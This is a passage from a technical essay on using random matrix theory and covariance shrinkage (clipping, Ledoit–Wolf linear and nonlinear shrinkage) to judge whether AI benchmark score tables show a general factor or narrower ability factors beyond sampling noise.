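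Correcting the first eigenvalue from 20.9 to 20.5 would change it by one-fifth of its random error. Most samples would give a value between 17 and 25, but pure noise in a table of this shape would hardly ever produce an eigenvalue above 4.

Sampling noise is therefore not a plausible explanation for a strong first factor. People disagree about its cause, but eigenvalue cut-offs can't settle that. The cut-offs matter for the second and later factors, where the true eigenvalue may be close to the threshold, as with the borderline second component in Epoch AI's data.

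### Small groups of benchmarks

A second factor would most plausibly come from a group of related benchmarks, such as several coding tests that have something in common beyond the general factor. Suppose there are m of them, and that their scores still correlate at r with each other after the general factor is removed. If the group is the only structure left, it has a true eigenvalue of 1 + (m − 1)r on a background of 1. It is therefore detectable only if

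(m − 1)r > √q

In the example, the general factor accounts for half of each benchmark's variance, so a residual correlation of r corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.5 + 0.5r. The thresholds are:

| Benchmarks in the group | Residual correlation needed | Ordinary correlation within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

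All other pairs correlate at 0.5. A factor shared by ten benchmarks is detectable even if their correlations with each other are barely above that, while two benchmarks would have to be close to duplicates. Whether an ability shows up as a factor therefore depends heavily on how many benchmarks test it. Coding has many benchmarks, so even a weak coding factor could be visible. An ability with two or three benchmarks could be just as distinct and still have its eigenvalue stay in the bulk.

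In practice the requirements are stricter than those in the table, because a group of benchmarks also contributes to the overall average, so the general factor absorbs some of what the group has in common. To a first approximation, this multiplies (m − 1)r by 1 − m/p. For five benchmarks out of forty (m = 5, p = 40), the threshold for r rises from 0.22 to 0.26, and for three out of forty, from 0.45 to 0.48.

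A group exactly at the threshold would also usually fail a significance test. With a background of 1, the largest noise eigenvalue falls below 3.73 in 95% of cases. A factor needs a true eigenvalue of about 2.3 to reach that limit on average, according to the inflation formula. With both adjustments, a group of five benchmarks needs a residual correlation of about 0.38 for a roughly even chance of detection, and a group of three needs about 0.72. The ordinary correlations within these groups would then be about 0.69 and 0.86, respectively.

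Adding unrelated benchmarks makes an existing group harder to find, because it raises q and adds nothing to the group. With eighty benchmarks instead of forty and the same fifty models, the basic threshold for a group of five rises from 0.22 to 0.32. Adding models has the opposite effect. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, a set of lecture notes, rearranges the threshold to give the critical number of observations. For a group of benchmarks this is

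n = p/((m − 1)r)²

Detecting a factor shared by three benchmarks would require more than 110 models if their residual correlation were 0.3, and more than 440 if it were 0.15.

### What a negative result does not show

Suppose an analyst removes the general factor from a table of forty benchmarks and fifty models and finds no further eigenvalue above the edge. This is good evidence against a broad second factor that substantially affects ten or twenty benchmarks, but almost no evidence against a group of three coding benchmarks with a residual correlation of 0.3. Such a group has (m − 1)r = 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.89, so the analyst should expect the same largest eigenvalue whether or not the group exists.

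Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, calculate the power of various tests, which is the probability of detecting a real factor. In large tables, if a factor is below the threshold, the power of any test based on the largest eigenvalue equals its false-positive rate. A test at the 5% level would therefore report the group of three in 5% of samples, whether or not the group exists.

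Tests that use all the sample eigenvalues can pick up some information about a factor below this limit, because even a weak factor slightly changes how the whole set of eigenvalues deviates from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Baron writes that below the critical number of samples there is "absolutely no hope whatsoever" of learning about the population from principal component analysis. Other researchers have called the threshold a fundamental limit for all detection based on sample eigenvalues, but Onatski and colleagues consider that too pessimistic because of the effect weak factors have on the whole set.

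The gain is small. Onatski and colleagues derive the highest power that any test based on the eigenvalues can reach when the noise variance is unknown. For the group of three, this maximum is about 8.5% at the 5% significance level. An older test by John, which measures how unequal the eigenvalues are, reaches about 8%. For five benchmarks with a residual correlation of 0.2, just below the threshold, the maximum is only about 16%. It approaches 100% at the threshold, but among factors below the threshold, a test could detect only those very close to it with high probability. Baron's pessimism is therefore close to right in practice for most weak groups.

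The limit applies when the analyst does not know in advance which benchmarks belong together. Someone who already suspects that three particular coding benchmarks form a group can average their three residual correlations. With fifty models and a true value of 0, this average has a standard error of about 0.08, so a true value of 0.3 would be significant at the 5% level in roughly 95% of samples. The data are therefore quite good for confirming the group, even though they are nearly useless for discovering it. The analyst must choose the benchmarks before looking at the correlations, because there are 9,880 ways to pick three benchmarks from forty, and the most strongly correlated trio will look impressive even if the correlations are pure noise.

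## Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and its nonlinear successors

Clipping changes only the eigenvalues it classifies as noise, whereas shrinkage adjusts the whole matrix without classifying them. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the sample matrix and a simpler matrix, the target, so every correlation moves part of the way towards its value in the target. The simplest target is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If this target has a weight of 0.2, called the shrinkage intensity, a sample correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.48.

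Shrinkage comes from the statistician Charles Stein, who showed in 1956 that when three or more quantities are estimated at once, combining the estimates can give a lower total squared error than treating each one separately. A correlation matrix for forty benchmarks contains 780 distinct correlations. Deciding how far to shrink them is difficult. In *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2004), Ledoit and Wolf derived the best amount of shrinkage and showed how to estimate it from the data.

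### The optimal intensity

Let R be the sample correlation matrix, C the true one, I the identity matrix and s the intensity. The estimate is

sI + (1 − s)R

Ledoit and Wolf measure its error by squaring the difference from C in every cell, adding up the squares and dividing by p. The best intensity then depends on two numbers:

- α² is the squared distance between I and C, which is the error from using the target alone.
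- β² is the expected squared distance between R and C, which is the error from using the sample alone.

The target is wrong by the same amount in every sample, so its error is all bias. The sample matrix is right on average but varies from sample to sample, so its error is all variance. Since the sampling errors average out to zero, there is no cross term, and the expected squared error of the estimate is

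s²α² + (1 − s)²β²

Setting the derivative to zero gives sα² = (1 − s)β², and therefore

s = β²/(α² + β²)

At the best intensity s, the expected error is (1 − s)β², so shrinkage removes a fraction s of the sample matrix's expected error and helps little when s is small.

The identity matrix has the same variance in every direction, so mixing it in leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and moves each eigenvalue λ to s + (1 − s)λ. Eigenvalues above 1 fall and those below 1 rise. This counteracts sampling noise, which spreads the eigenvalues out. Ledoit and Wolf show that, in expectation, the average squared distance of the sample eigenvalues from their mean exceeds that of the true eigenvalues by β².

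The optimal shrinkage intensity leaves the eigenvalues less spread out than the true ones. Ledoit and Wolf explain that statisticians should avoid extreme eigenvalues "because they know that they have the wrong eigenvectors". If the estimated direction of largest variance is slightly off, the true variance in that direction is below the maximum.

### Estimating the intensity from one table

Both α² and β² depend on the unknown matrix C. Their sum is easy to estimate, because it equals the expected squared distance between R and I, and an analyst can compute that distance directly:

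d² = ‖R − I‖²

Here ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries divided by p. To estimate β², Ledoit and Wolf use the fact that R is an average of n matrices, one per model. The matrix for model k is zₖzₖᵀ, where zₖ is the column of that model's standardised scores, so its entries are the products of the scores on each pair of benchmarks. If these single-model matrices differ a lot, their average is imprecise. The estimate of β² is

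b² = (1/n²) Σ ‖zₖzₖᵀ − R‖²

where the sum runs over the models. The estimated intensity is b²/d², or 1 if b² happens to be larger than d². (The review by Bun and colleagues prints this formula with the two quantities interchanged, so it is safer not to copy it from there.)

The recipe does not require normally distributed scores, and in Ledoit and Wolf's simulations it worked well once there were about 20 observations and 20 variables. It assumes, however, that the models are independent. If many of the fifty models are near-copies, b² underestimates the error in R, and the analyst shrinks too little.

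### The example with forty benchmarks

In the artificial population, each row of C has thirty-nine correlations of 0.5, so α² = 39 × 0.25 = 9.75. With fifty models, the sampling variance is (1 + 0.25)/50 = 0.025 for each off-diagonal entry of R and 2/50 = 0.04 for each diagonal entry, so β² = 39 × 0.025 + 0.04 = 1.015. The optimal intensity is therefore 1.015/(9.75 + 1.015), or about 0.09.

This is a surprisingly low value for a table with only 1.25 models per benchmark. The reason is that the general factor puts the true matrix very far from the identity, so α² is much larger than β². With weaker correlations and the same table size, the intensity would be much higher:

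| True correlation between all benchmarks | Optimal intensity |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 |

The dimension ratio q hardly affects the shrinkage intensity when the benchmarks share a strong factor. Going from 40 to 400 benchmarks with the same fifty models raises q from 0.8 to 8, but the intensity stays at 0.09 because α² and β² both grow roughly in proportion to the number of benchmarks.

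An intensity of 0.09 does very little to the noise. The Marchenko–Pastur law puts the thirty-nine noise eigenvalues between about 0.01 and 1.79, and shrinkage moves this range to between 0.10 and 1.72. All of them should be 0.5. Clipping does much better here:

| | True | Sample | Shrunk towards identity | Clipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First eigenvalue | 20.5 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| Noise eigenvalues | 0.5 | 0.01 to 1.79 | 0.10 to 1.72 | 0.49 |
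| Expected squared error | 0 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Linear shrinkage also pulls the first eigenvalue down too far, from 20.9 to 19.0, and lowers the average correlation from 0.50 to 0.45, because it applies the same intensity to every eigenvalue. The best intensity would be about 0.44 for the noise eigenvalues alone and near 0 for the first eigenvalue. Squared error gives most of the weight to the first eigenvalue because it is so large.

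Even clipping removes only about 18% of the squared error. About 41% of the error in R is in the size of the general factor, and another 39% comes from the uneven weights in the first eigenvector. Cleaning the small eigenvalues can remove only the 19% that is noise among the other thirty-nine directions.

An investor would still benefit from linear shrinkage, because portfolio calculations use the inverse of the matrix, which turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest. A matrix is well-conditioned if the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest is moderate. This ratio is 41 for the true matrix. By the large-table formulas, it is about 3,700 for the sample matrix, and shrinkage reduces it to about 190.

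These figures, like the rest of the example, treat the benchmark variances as known. Ordinary correlations vary less from sample to sample, so the optimal intensity for an ordinary correlation matrix would be about 0.04. The standard recipe would still give about 0.1 on standardised scores, because b² does not account for the precision gained by standardising. The recipe therefore shrinks roughly twice as much as it should when the table has a strong general factor.

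### The choice of target

The identity is an odd target for benchmarks, since nobody expects their correlations to be zero. Stocks have the same problem, because most rise and fall with the market. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, Ledoit and Wolf (2003) argue that "nobody should be using the sample covariance matrix" to choose a portfolio, because the optimiser favours the stocks with the largest estimation errors. JuliaHub's software documentation, *Linear shrinkage estimators*, lists six targets. Two targets that Ledoit and Wolf proposed for stocks are the most relevant to benchmarks.

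The first is constant correlation. *Cross-validated covariance estimators for high-dimensional minimum-variance portfolios* (Husmann, Shivarova and Steinert, 2019) describes this target, which gives every pair of stocks the average sample correlation and leaves each stock's variance unchanged. In the example, the average correlation is usually within about 0.05 of the true 0.5, so the target is almost identical to the true matrix and the optimal intensity is close to 1. No other method could do much better on this example, but only because the artificial population has exactly the structure that the target assumes.

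The other is a single-factor target, in which two benchmarks correlate only because both follow a common factor. Their target correlation is the product of their correlations with that factor. Weatherwax's (2010) program, based on Ledoit and Wolf's method, uses the average of all the variables as the factor. This target suits real tables better because some benchmarks follow the common factor more closely than others. In the example, each of the forty benchmarks has a correlation of 0.716 with their average, so the target correlation between any two is 0.716², or 0.51.

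Both targets contain a general factor by construction. If the average correlation is clearly positive, the constant-correlation target has one large eigenvalue whose eigenvector weights all benchmarks equally, whatever pattern of correlations produced that average. Suppose forty benchmarks form two groups of twenty, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and zero between the groups. The true matrix has two eigenvalues of 12.4, one for each group. Because these eigenvalues are equal, the average of all forty benchmarks and the contrast between the two groups are also eigenvectors, and they explain equal shares of the variance.

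The average correlation in this population is 0.29. In the constant-correlation target, the average of all benchmarks keeps its eigenvalue of 12.4, but the contrast between the groups has an eigenvalue of 0.71. If the target is treated as known, the optimal shrinkage intensity with fifty models is about 0.21, which lowers the contrast's eigenvalue to 9.9. With ten models, the optimal intensity is about 0.58 and the eigenvalue falls to 5.7, so the estimated matrix appears to have a general factor more than twice as large as any other factor. The fewer the models, the more one-dimensional the matrix appears.

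The single-factor target can produce a general factor when all the true correlations are zero. Each of forty uncorrelated benchmarks still correlates at 0.158 with their average, because it is part of that average. The target therefore gives each pair a correlation of 0.025, even without sampling noise. Its first eigenvalue is about 2.0, and the corresponding eigenvector has positive weights on every benchmark. Taking the factor from outside the table avoids this artefact, but the target still has only one factor.

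These targets can still give good estimates. If an analyst has good reasons to expect a general factor, building it into the target uses that knowledge and reduces the error. But the analyst can't then present the general factor in the shrunk matrix as a finding.

### Nonlinear shrinkage

Linear shrinkage fails in the example because it applies the same intensity to every eigenvalue. *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2012) gives each eigenvalue its own intensity. According to the paper, linear shrinkage captures most of the possible improvement when q is large or the true eigenvalues are close together, but hardly helps when q is small or the true eigenvalues are widely dispersed. A table with a strong general factor has very dispersed eigenvalues.

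The method keeps the eigenvectors of the sample matrix and looks for the best eigenvalues to go with them. Let uᵢ be a sample eigenvector, and let μⱼ and vⱼ be the true eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The squared error is smallest if the new eigenvalue is

ξᵢ = uᵢᵀCuᵢ = Σⱼ μⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)²

The true variance along an estimated eigenvector is an average of the true eigenvalues, weighted by the estimated eigenvector's squared overlap with each true eigenvector. If an estimated eigenvector overlaps equally with many true ones, the true variance along it is roughly the average of their eigenvalues.

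Statisticians call this an oracle estimator because computing it requires the unknown matrix C. Lin and Pan (2024), in *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators*, point out that it still reduces the problem to estimating one number per variable. For 40 benchmarks, that means estimating 40 numbers instead of the 820 distinct entries of a covariance matrix.

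In 2011 Olivier Ledoit and Sandrine Péché found that these numbers can be approximated in large tables without knowing C. In the notation of Bun and colleagues, the formula is

ξ(λ) = λ / |1 − q + qλg(λ)|²

where g(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − λⱼ) over all the sample eigenvalues λⱼ. To avoid dividing by zero, one adds a small imaginary number to λ when computing g, so the vertical bars denote the size of a complex number. Bun and colleagues use an imaginary part of size 1/√p.

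The function g depends on where the other eigenvalues lie relative to λ. Those below λ contribute positive terms and those above it contribute negative ones, with the closest contributing most. If λ is at the upper end, g is positive and the denominator is greater than 1, so the formula lowers λ. If λ is at the lower end, g is negative and the denominator is less than 1, so the formula raises λ. Each eigenvalue therefore moves towards the others by an amount that depends on how many there are and how close they are.

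In the large-table limit, the denominator in the example equals λ/0.5 throughout the bulk, so the formula returns the correct value of 0.5 for every noise eigenvalue. It also lowers the first eigenvalue from 20.9 to 20.1, an adjustment that clipping omits. The expected squared error falls by about 19%, barely more than with clipping. The example is ideal for clipping because the true eigenvalues below the edge are all equal. If the bulk contains real structure, as Livan and colleagues found for stocks, nonlinear shrinkage can keep some of the differences that clipping would erase.

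The formula also gives the variance that a principal component explains. Analysts usually report the sample eigenvalue for this, but Ledoit and Wolf (2013) point out in *Spectrum Estimation* that the correct value is ξ, which differs from the true eigenvalue too. For a strong general factor the difference is small. In the example, the sample eigenvalue is 20.9, the true eigenvalue is 20.5 and ξ is 20.1, all between 50% and 52% of the total. For a second component with a sample eigenvalue of 2.5, the true eigenvalue would be about 2.0 and ξ about 1.5. An analyst would report that this component explains 6.3% of the variance, but in a new sample of models the same weights would explain only about 3.9%.

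Later work made the formula easier to use. The limiting distribution of the eigenvalues is smooth, but a real table provides only p separate values, so the 2012 paper used an estimate of the smooth distribution. Its method covered only tables with fewer variables than observations. The 2013 paper extended the method to tables with more variables than observations, using a numerical search for a set of true eigenvalues that would produce the observed ones. *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2020) replaced this search with an explicit formula. *Cleaning correlation matrices with external information* (Valeyre, 2026) describes Ledoit and Wolf's 2022 quadratic-inverse shrinkage as the most recent form.

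Bun and colleagues use a simpler version that computes g directly from the observed eigenvalues and then corrects its tendency to make the small ones too small. With 500 simulated variables, it was about as accurate as the numerical search and took 0.03 seconds instead of 33.5. With 100 variables, the search was more accurate, with a mean squared error relative to the oracle of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the simpler version. Benchmark tables are small, so computing time is no reason to prefer the simpler version.

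All these methods are rotationally invariant estimators, meaning that replacing the benchmarks with rotated mixtures of them would rotate the estimate in the same way. This is equivalent to keeping the sample eigenvectors, which is sensible if nothing is known about the true ones. Linear shrinkage towards the identity and clipping also belong to this class. Bun and colleagues concede that the assumption is not ideal for stocks, because the first eigenvector clearly points towards equal weights on all of them. It is not ideal for benchmarks with a general factor for the same reason.

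### Portfolio tests

Nobody knows the true correlation matrix of the stock market, so researchers compare the methods by the risk of the portfolios each one produces. Bun and colleagues used 500 stocks each from the United States (1966–2012), Japan (1993–2016) and Europe (1996–2016). They estimated the correlations from 1,000 trading days, so q = 0.5, then built a portfolio and measured its risk over the next 60 days, repeating this over the whole period. They also divided the returns by an estimate of each day's volatility, so that the results would depend on the correlations and not on changes in market volatility.

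The minimum-variance portfolio is the mix of stocks with the lowest predicted risk. Its actual risk, as an annualised volatility in per cent, was:

| Method | United States | Japan | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | 10.4 | 30.0 | 13.2 |
| Linear shrinkage | 10.5 | 29.5 | 13.2 |
| Clipping | 10.6 | 30.4 | 13.6 |
| No cleaning | 11.6 | 32.3 | 14.6 |
| Identity matrix | 15.0 | 31.6 | 20.1 |

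In the United States, each of the three methods reduced the risk by about a tenth compared with the raw matrix. The identity matrix, which ignores correlations, was much worse than the raw matrix.

The differences between the three cleaning methods are much smaller. The American figures have standard errors of about 0.12, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 is not strong evidence that one method is better. Bun and colleagues describe the advantage of nonlinear shrinkage as significant everywhere except perhaps for this portfolio in Japan. Linear shrinkage did best there, but the standard errors are about 2.9. Because the methods were tested on the same days, the differences are probably more precise than the individual figures, but the published standard errors alone do not establish the ranking. The test may also be slightly unfair to clipping, because Bun and colleagues placed the noise edge at (1 +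 √q)² without correcting it for the market factor.

Nonlinear shrinkage has a clearer advantage for some other portfolios. Bun and colleagues tested one that bets on each stock reversing its last daily move. In Europe, its risk was 7.85% with nonlinear shrinkage, 9.26% with linear shrinkage and 9.35% with clipping, with standard errors below 0.1. They also ran smaller tests with 100 stocks and the same q, which are closer in size to benchmark tables. In these tests, the ranking for the minimum-variance portfolio was less consistent. Nonlinear shrinkage did best in the United States (12.1%, against 12.2% for clipping and 12.3% for linear shrinkage), clipping in Europe and linear shrinkage in Japan.

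Bun and colleagues also checked the formula directly on the same data. Because ξ is the true variance along an estimated eigenvector, they treated each eigenvector as a portfolio and measured its variance over the following 60 days. For American stocks, the formula's predictions were very close to the measured averages. For Japan and Europe, the fit improved when they set q about 20% and 10% higher, respectively, than its actual value, as if there had been fewer trading days. They attribute this to weak correlations between one day's returns and the next. Related models in a benchmark table would have a similar but probably much larger effect.

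Other studies show that the ranking depends on which methods are included. *Precision versus Shrinkage* (Dutta and Jain, 2023) found that nonlinear shrinkage beat linear shrinkage on stocks from India's Nifty 500 index, and that a method from random matrix theory was comparable with some of the shrinkage methods. All of these were beaten by graphical models, which estimate the inverse matrix directly and usually assume that most pairs of stocks are unrelated once all other stocks are held constant. Husmann and colleagues also got very good results from such a model on American stocks.

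That assumption fits poorly when benchmarks share a general factor. In the example, any two benchmarks still have a partial correlation of 0.025 after controlling for the other thirty-eight. Each of these 780 partial correlations is small enough to look like zero, but together they account for the whole general factor.

Husmann and colleagues also tried choosing the intensity by cross-validation, which tests different values on data left out of the estimation. Choosing the value that gave the lowest portfolio risk improved every method except nonlinear shrinkage, which it hardly affected. A benchmark analyst could similarly estimate the matrix with some models left out and choose the intensity that best predicts those models' scores. This would avoid relying on b², but near-copies of the same model would have to be left out together.

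### Correcting the eigenvectors

In the example, the uneven weights of the first eigenvector cause twice as much squared error as all the noise in the bulk. No rotationally invariant estimator can correct them. Valeyre's method, published in November 2026, does so by using groups of variables that the analyst knows in advance:

1. For each group, find the weights that give the largest variance using only the variables in that group.
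2. Allow the leading eigenvectors of the whole matrix to be only combinations of these group portfolios.
3. Replace all the other eigenvalues by their average.
4. Rescale the matrix so that the diagonal entries are 1.

Valeyre tested the method on 47 futures in three groups: stock indices, bonds and currencies. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The method needs about 50 parameters for them, compared with 1,081 separate correlations. The test compared Sharpe ratios, which divide a portfolio's average excess return by its volatility, from 1993 to 2018. With about 150 weekly returns per estimate, the ratio was 1.28 with the new method, 1.24 with nonlinear shrinkage and 1.17 with the raw matrix. With only about 20 weekly returns, the gap between the first two grew, with ratios of 1.05 for the new method and 0.93 for nonlinear shrinkage.

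These differences are small. Valeyre puts the statistical error of a single Sharpe ratio at about 0.2. The differences between ratios are more precise than the individual ratios because the portfolios are strongly correlated, but Valeyre did not test whether they are significant. In a simulation, the method had a much bigger advantage, with an error of 2.09 against 2.99 for nonlinear shrinkage, but Valeyre generated the data from a matrix with exactly the structure that the method assumes.

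For benchmarks, the groups could be mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The method would be useful to an analyst with few models and good reasons for the grouping. But the analyst sets the number of factors by choosing the number of groups. With all the benchmarks in one group, the method is the same as keeping the first eigenvalue and clipping the rest. Valeyre warns that the method erases any real structure the groups do not describe, so a coding factor would be lost if the analyst had grouped the benchmarks by language instead.

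Another recent approach leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and improves the correction of the eigenvalues. Valeyre reports that Bongiorno and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to transform the eigenvalues in a way that minimises the actual risk of the resulting portfolios. Decades of daily returns provide many training examples. Benchmark analysts have much less training data and no shared objective equivalent to portfolio risk.

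### Why a good estimate is not a test

Shrinkage is designed to give a matrix that is as close as possible to the true one on average. It doesn't provide the null model or the known false-positive rate needed to test for a factor. The shrinkage intensity is 1 when there are no true correlations and low when they are strong, but it can't be used to count factors because its formula depends only on the average squared correlation. With fifty models, the optimal intensity towards the identity is the same, 0.12, for the population with two unrelated groups of twenty benchmarks and for one with a single general factor and correlations of 0.42 between all the benchmarks.

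The shrunk eigenvalues do not help either. Shrinkage towards the identity moves every eigenvalue by the same rule and keeps them in the same order. A comparison with the noise edge is valid only if the analyst moves the edge by that rule too, and then the same eigenvalues are above it as before. In the example, the second eigenvalue of the shrunk matrix is still about 1.6 in a typical sample, more than three times its true value. An analyst who used no edge and believed that shrinkage had removed the noise could easily mistake it for a second ability.

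Nonlinear shrinkage can mislead in the opposite direction, by omitting a real ability even when the estimate is close to the best possible. Suppose that three coding benchmarks have a residual correlation of 0.3, which is too weak for their shared factor to separate from the bulk. The best estimate then gives all the directions in the bulk nearly the same variance, so the coding factor disappears. This barely affects accuracy, because missing those three correlations completely would add only about 0.003 to an expected squared error of about 0.8.

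A shrunk correlation matrix is usually better than the raw one for predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, and shrinking towards a target with a general factor may work better still. To decide whether a coding factor exists, the analyst should instead compare the raw eigenvalues with the corrected noise edge, or test a group of benchmarks chosen in advance. A study that reports a dominant first component after shrinking towards constant correlation should also publish the raw eigenvalues, so that readers can tell how much of the component came from the target.

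## What real benchmark tables show against a noise baseline

The argument that AI models share a general factor starts from a large first component in a score table. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. The first eigenvalue is above the noise edge.
2. All benchmarks have positive weights on the first component.
3. The models are independent of each other.
4. The models come from one stable population.
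5. The scores suit linear correlation.
6. The table is complete.

If all six premises hold, the general factor exists in the population and not only in the sample, whatever its cause. We can test the first two directly with published tables. Later sections examine the other four, which determine whether the noise edge is the right standard of comparison.

### The size of the first eigenvalue

Many studies report correlations or shares of variance but no eigenvalues. The average correlation r̄ still gives a lower limit. If an analyst adds up p standardised benchmarks with equal weights of 1/√p, the composite has a variance of 1 + (p − 1)r̄. No composite has a larger variance than the first component, so

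λ₁ ≥ 1 + (p − 1)r̄

The largest table comes from a preprint, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023), which analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 22 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, so the first eigenvalue is at least 18.6 out of a total of 22. A second table, with 88 models and ten tests from the GLUE leaderboard of language tasks, had the same average correlation. In both tables, the general factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

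A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The 85% figure comes from the preprint and does not apply to the 591 models. It probably differs from 65.6% mainly because of the tests and the statistical model. In the preprint's larger table, 19 of the 22 tests were sections of the exam-question benchmark MMLU. Ilić and Gignac combined many such sections into composites and assigned part of the shared variance to a second, narrower factor. Without that second factor, the first component of their published correlation matrix accounts for 76% of the variance.

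Most of these studies use factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but leaves out the variance specific to each benchmark. The first principal component therefore explains at least as much of the variance as any single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They found one factor that explains 75% of the variance, so the first eigenvalue is at least 7.5.

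Two studies each report several factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used 29 early models and 27 tasks from the HELM test suite. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and the correlation matrix in the paper's appendix has a first eigenvalue of about 16.4. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. A task's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. On the factor for general language understanding, the squared loadings of the nine strongest tasks add up to 6.0, so the first eigenvalue must be at least about 6.

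The noise edges below are for completely uncorrelated benchmarks, which is the right null model for the first eigenvalue:

| Study | Benchmarks | Models | q | Noise edge | First eigenvalue | Factors reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 29 | 0.93 | 3.86 | 16.4 | 3 |
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 22 | 1,232 | 0.02 | 1.29 | at least 18.6 | 1 |
| Ilić, GLUE | 10 | 88 | 0.11 | 1.79 | at least 8.6 | 1 |
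| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 591 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 9.1 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 | 60 | 0.73 | 3.45 | at least 6.0 | 8 |
| Krakauer | 5 | 19 | 0.26 | 2.29 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 156 | 0.06 | 1.57 | at least 7.5 | 1 |

The first eigenvalue of every table is well above its noise edge, including those of the two tables that yielded three and eight factors. Finding several factors is therefore not evidence against a strong first component.

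### Are all the weights positive?

Every benchmark in Haznitrama and colleagues' table has a loading above 0.76. In Ilić's larger table, the lowest loading is 0.57, for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The correlations in Ilić and Gignac's table are all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99, so the weights of the first eigenvector must all be positive too.

The data of Burnell and colleagues come closest to an exception. Five of their 351 correlations are negative, and the largest is −0.25, between a law-school admission test and a film-review classification task. But each task's positive correlations far outweigh its negative ones, and the first component has positive weights on all 27 tasks. Maimon and colleagues report some negative loadings on individual skills, but they had split the shared variance into eight factors, so we can infer little about the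 first component from those loadings.

It is less clear whether the same is true of benchmarks outside these tables. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests for AI models. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. This may be an exception, but the study tested only ten models, so the standard error is about 0.37. The three tests combined correlated at 0.86 with the same average.

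### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

The studies differ in their models, their benchmarks and how they count factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, subject to an 85% threshold for cumulative variance. For 44 uncorrelated benchmarks and 60 models, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies about 18 eigenvalues above 1. If all the true correlations were 0.5, there would be about eight, one from the general factor and seven from noise. A population with only one factor could therefore produce as many factors as Maimon and colleagues found.

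I don't think that all seven of their other factors are noise, though.

In such a one-factor population, the first eight components would account for about 72% of the variance, less than the 85% that Maimon and colleagues required. Their factors also rotated by less than 14 degrees when they removed 30% of the models, and noise components are usually less stable than that. But this was not a replication, because the reduced tables shared most of their models with the full one.

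The weakest factors are still doubtful. The strongest loadings on the social and ethical judgement factor are 0.38 and −0.35. In a table with 44 tasks, a noise component with an eigenvalue of 1 has typical loadings of 0.15, and its largest would be about 0.37.

Burnell and colleagues chose three factors with the Hull method, which balances a model's fit against its complexity, and a Bayesian analysis also gave three. They interpret the factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together the factors account for 82% of the variance, or about 22.1 of 27. The first component accounts for 16.4, so the second and third together account for at least 5.7. The noise edge, corrected for the first component, is about 1.6, so the second component is clearly above it and the third probably is.

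A few unusual models produce much of this structure. Burnell and colleagues publish each model's score on each factor. Two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, account for 78% of the sum of squared reasoning scores. The smallest InstructGPT model's language modelling score, −4.00, accounts for 56% of the sum of squares for that factor. Without these three models, the reasoning and language modelling factors might look quite different.

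After extracting several factors, analysts usually also rotate them, replacing them with mixtures that are easier to interpret. The mixtures explain the same total variance, but the general factor is spread across them. The rotated factors of Burnell and colleagues account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, while the first component of the same matrix accounts for 61%. Ilić warns that rotations that keep the factors uncorrelated "mathematically preclude the extraction of g". Maimon and colleagues assume uncorrelated skills, so their method could not have produced one general factor alongside narrower ones.

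Parallel analysis can cause the opposite error. Ilić and Gignac used it and found one factor, but a one-factor model fitted their data poorly. Shadowing, in which a strong first factor raises the threshold for the others, explains the conflict. The second eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is about 1.03. Its eigenvector contrasts the mathematics tests with the language and knowledge tests, most strongly HellaSwag, which asks models to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. In random data of the same shape, the second eigenvalue is about 1.2, so this component fails the test. But the first component leaves only 2.9 of the total variance of 12, so the corrected noise edge is about 0.34. Even if every test had as much variance left as the one with the most, the edge would be only 0.78. The second component is therefore much too large to be sampling noise, if the 591 models are independent.

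The single-factor result from Haznitrama and colleagues has the same weakness. With ten benchmarks and 156 models, a standard parallel analysis of components keeps a second component only if its eigenvalue exceeds about 1.3, while the corrected edge is at most 0.44. A second factor could easily have an eigenvalue between the two and be missed.

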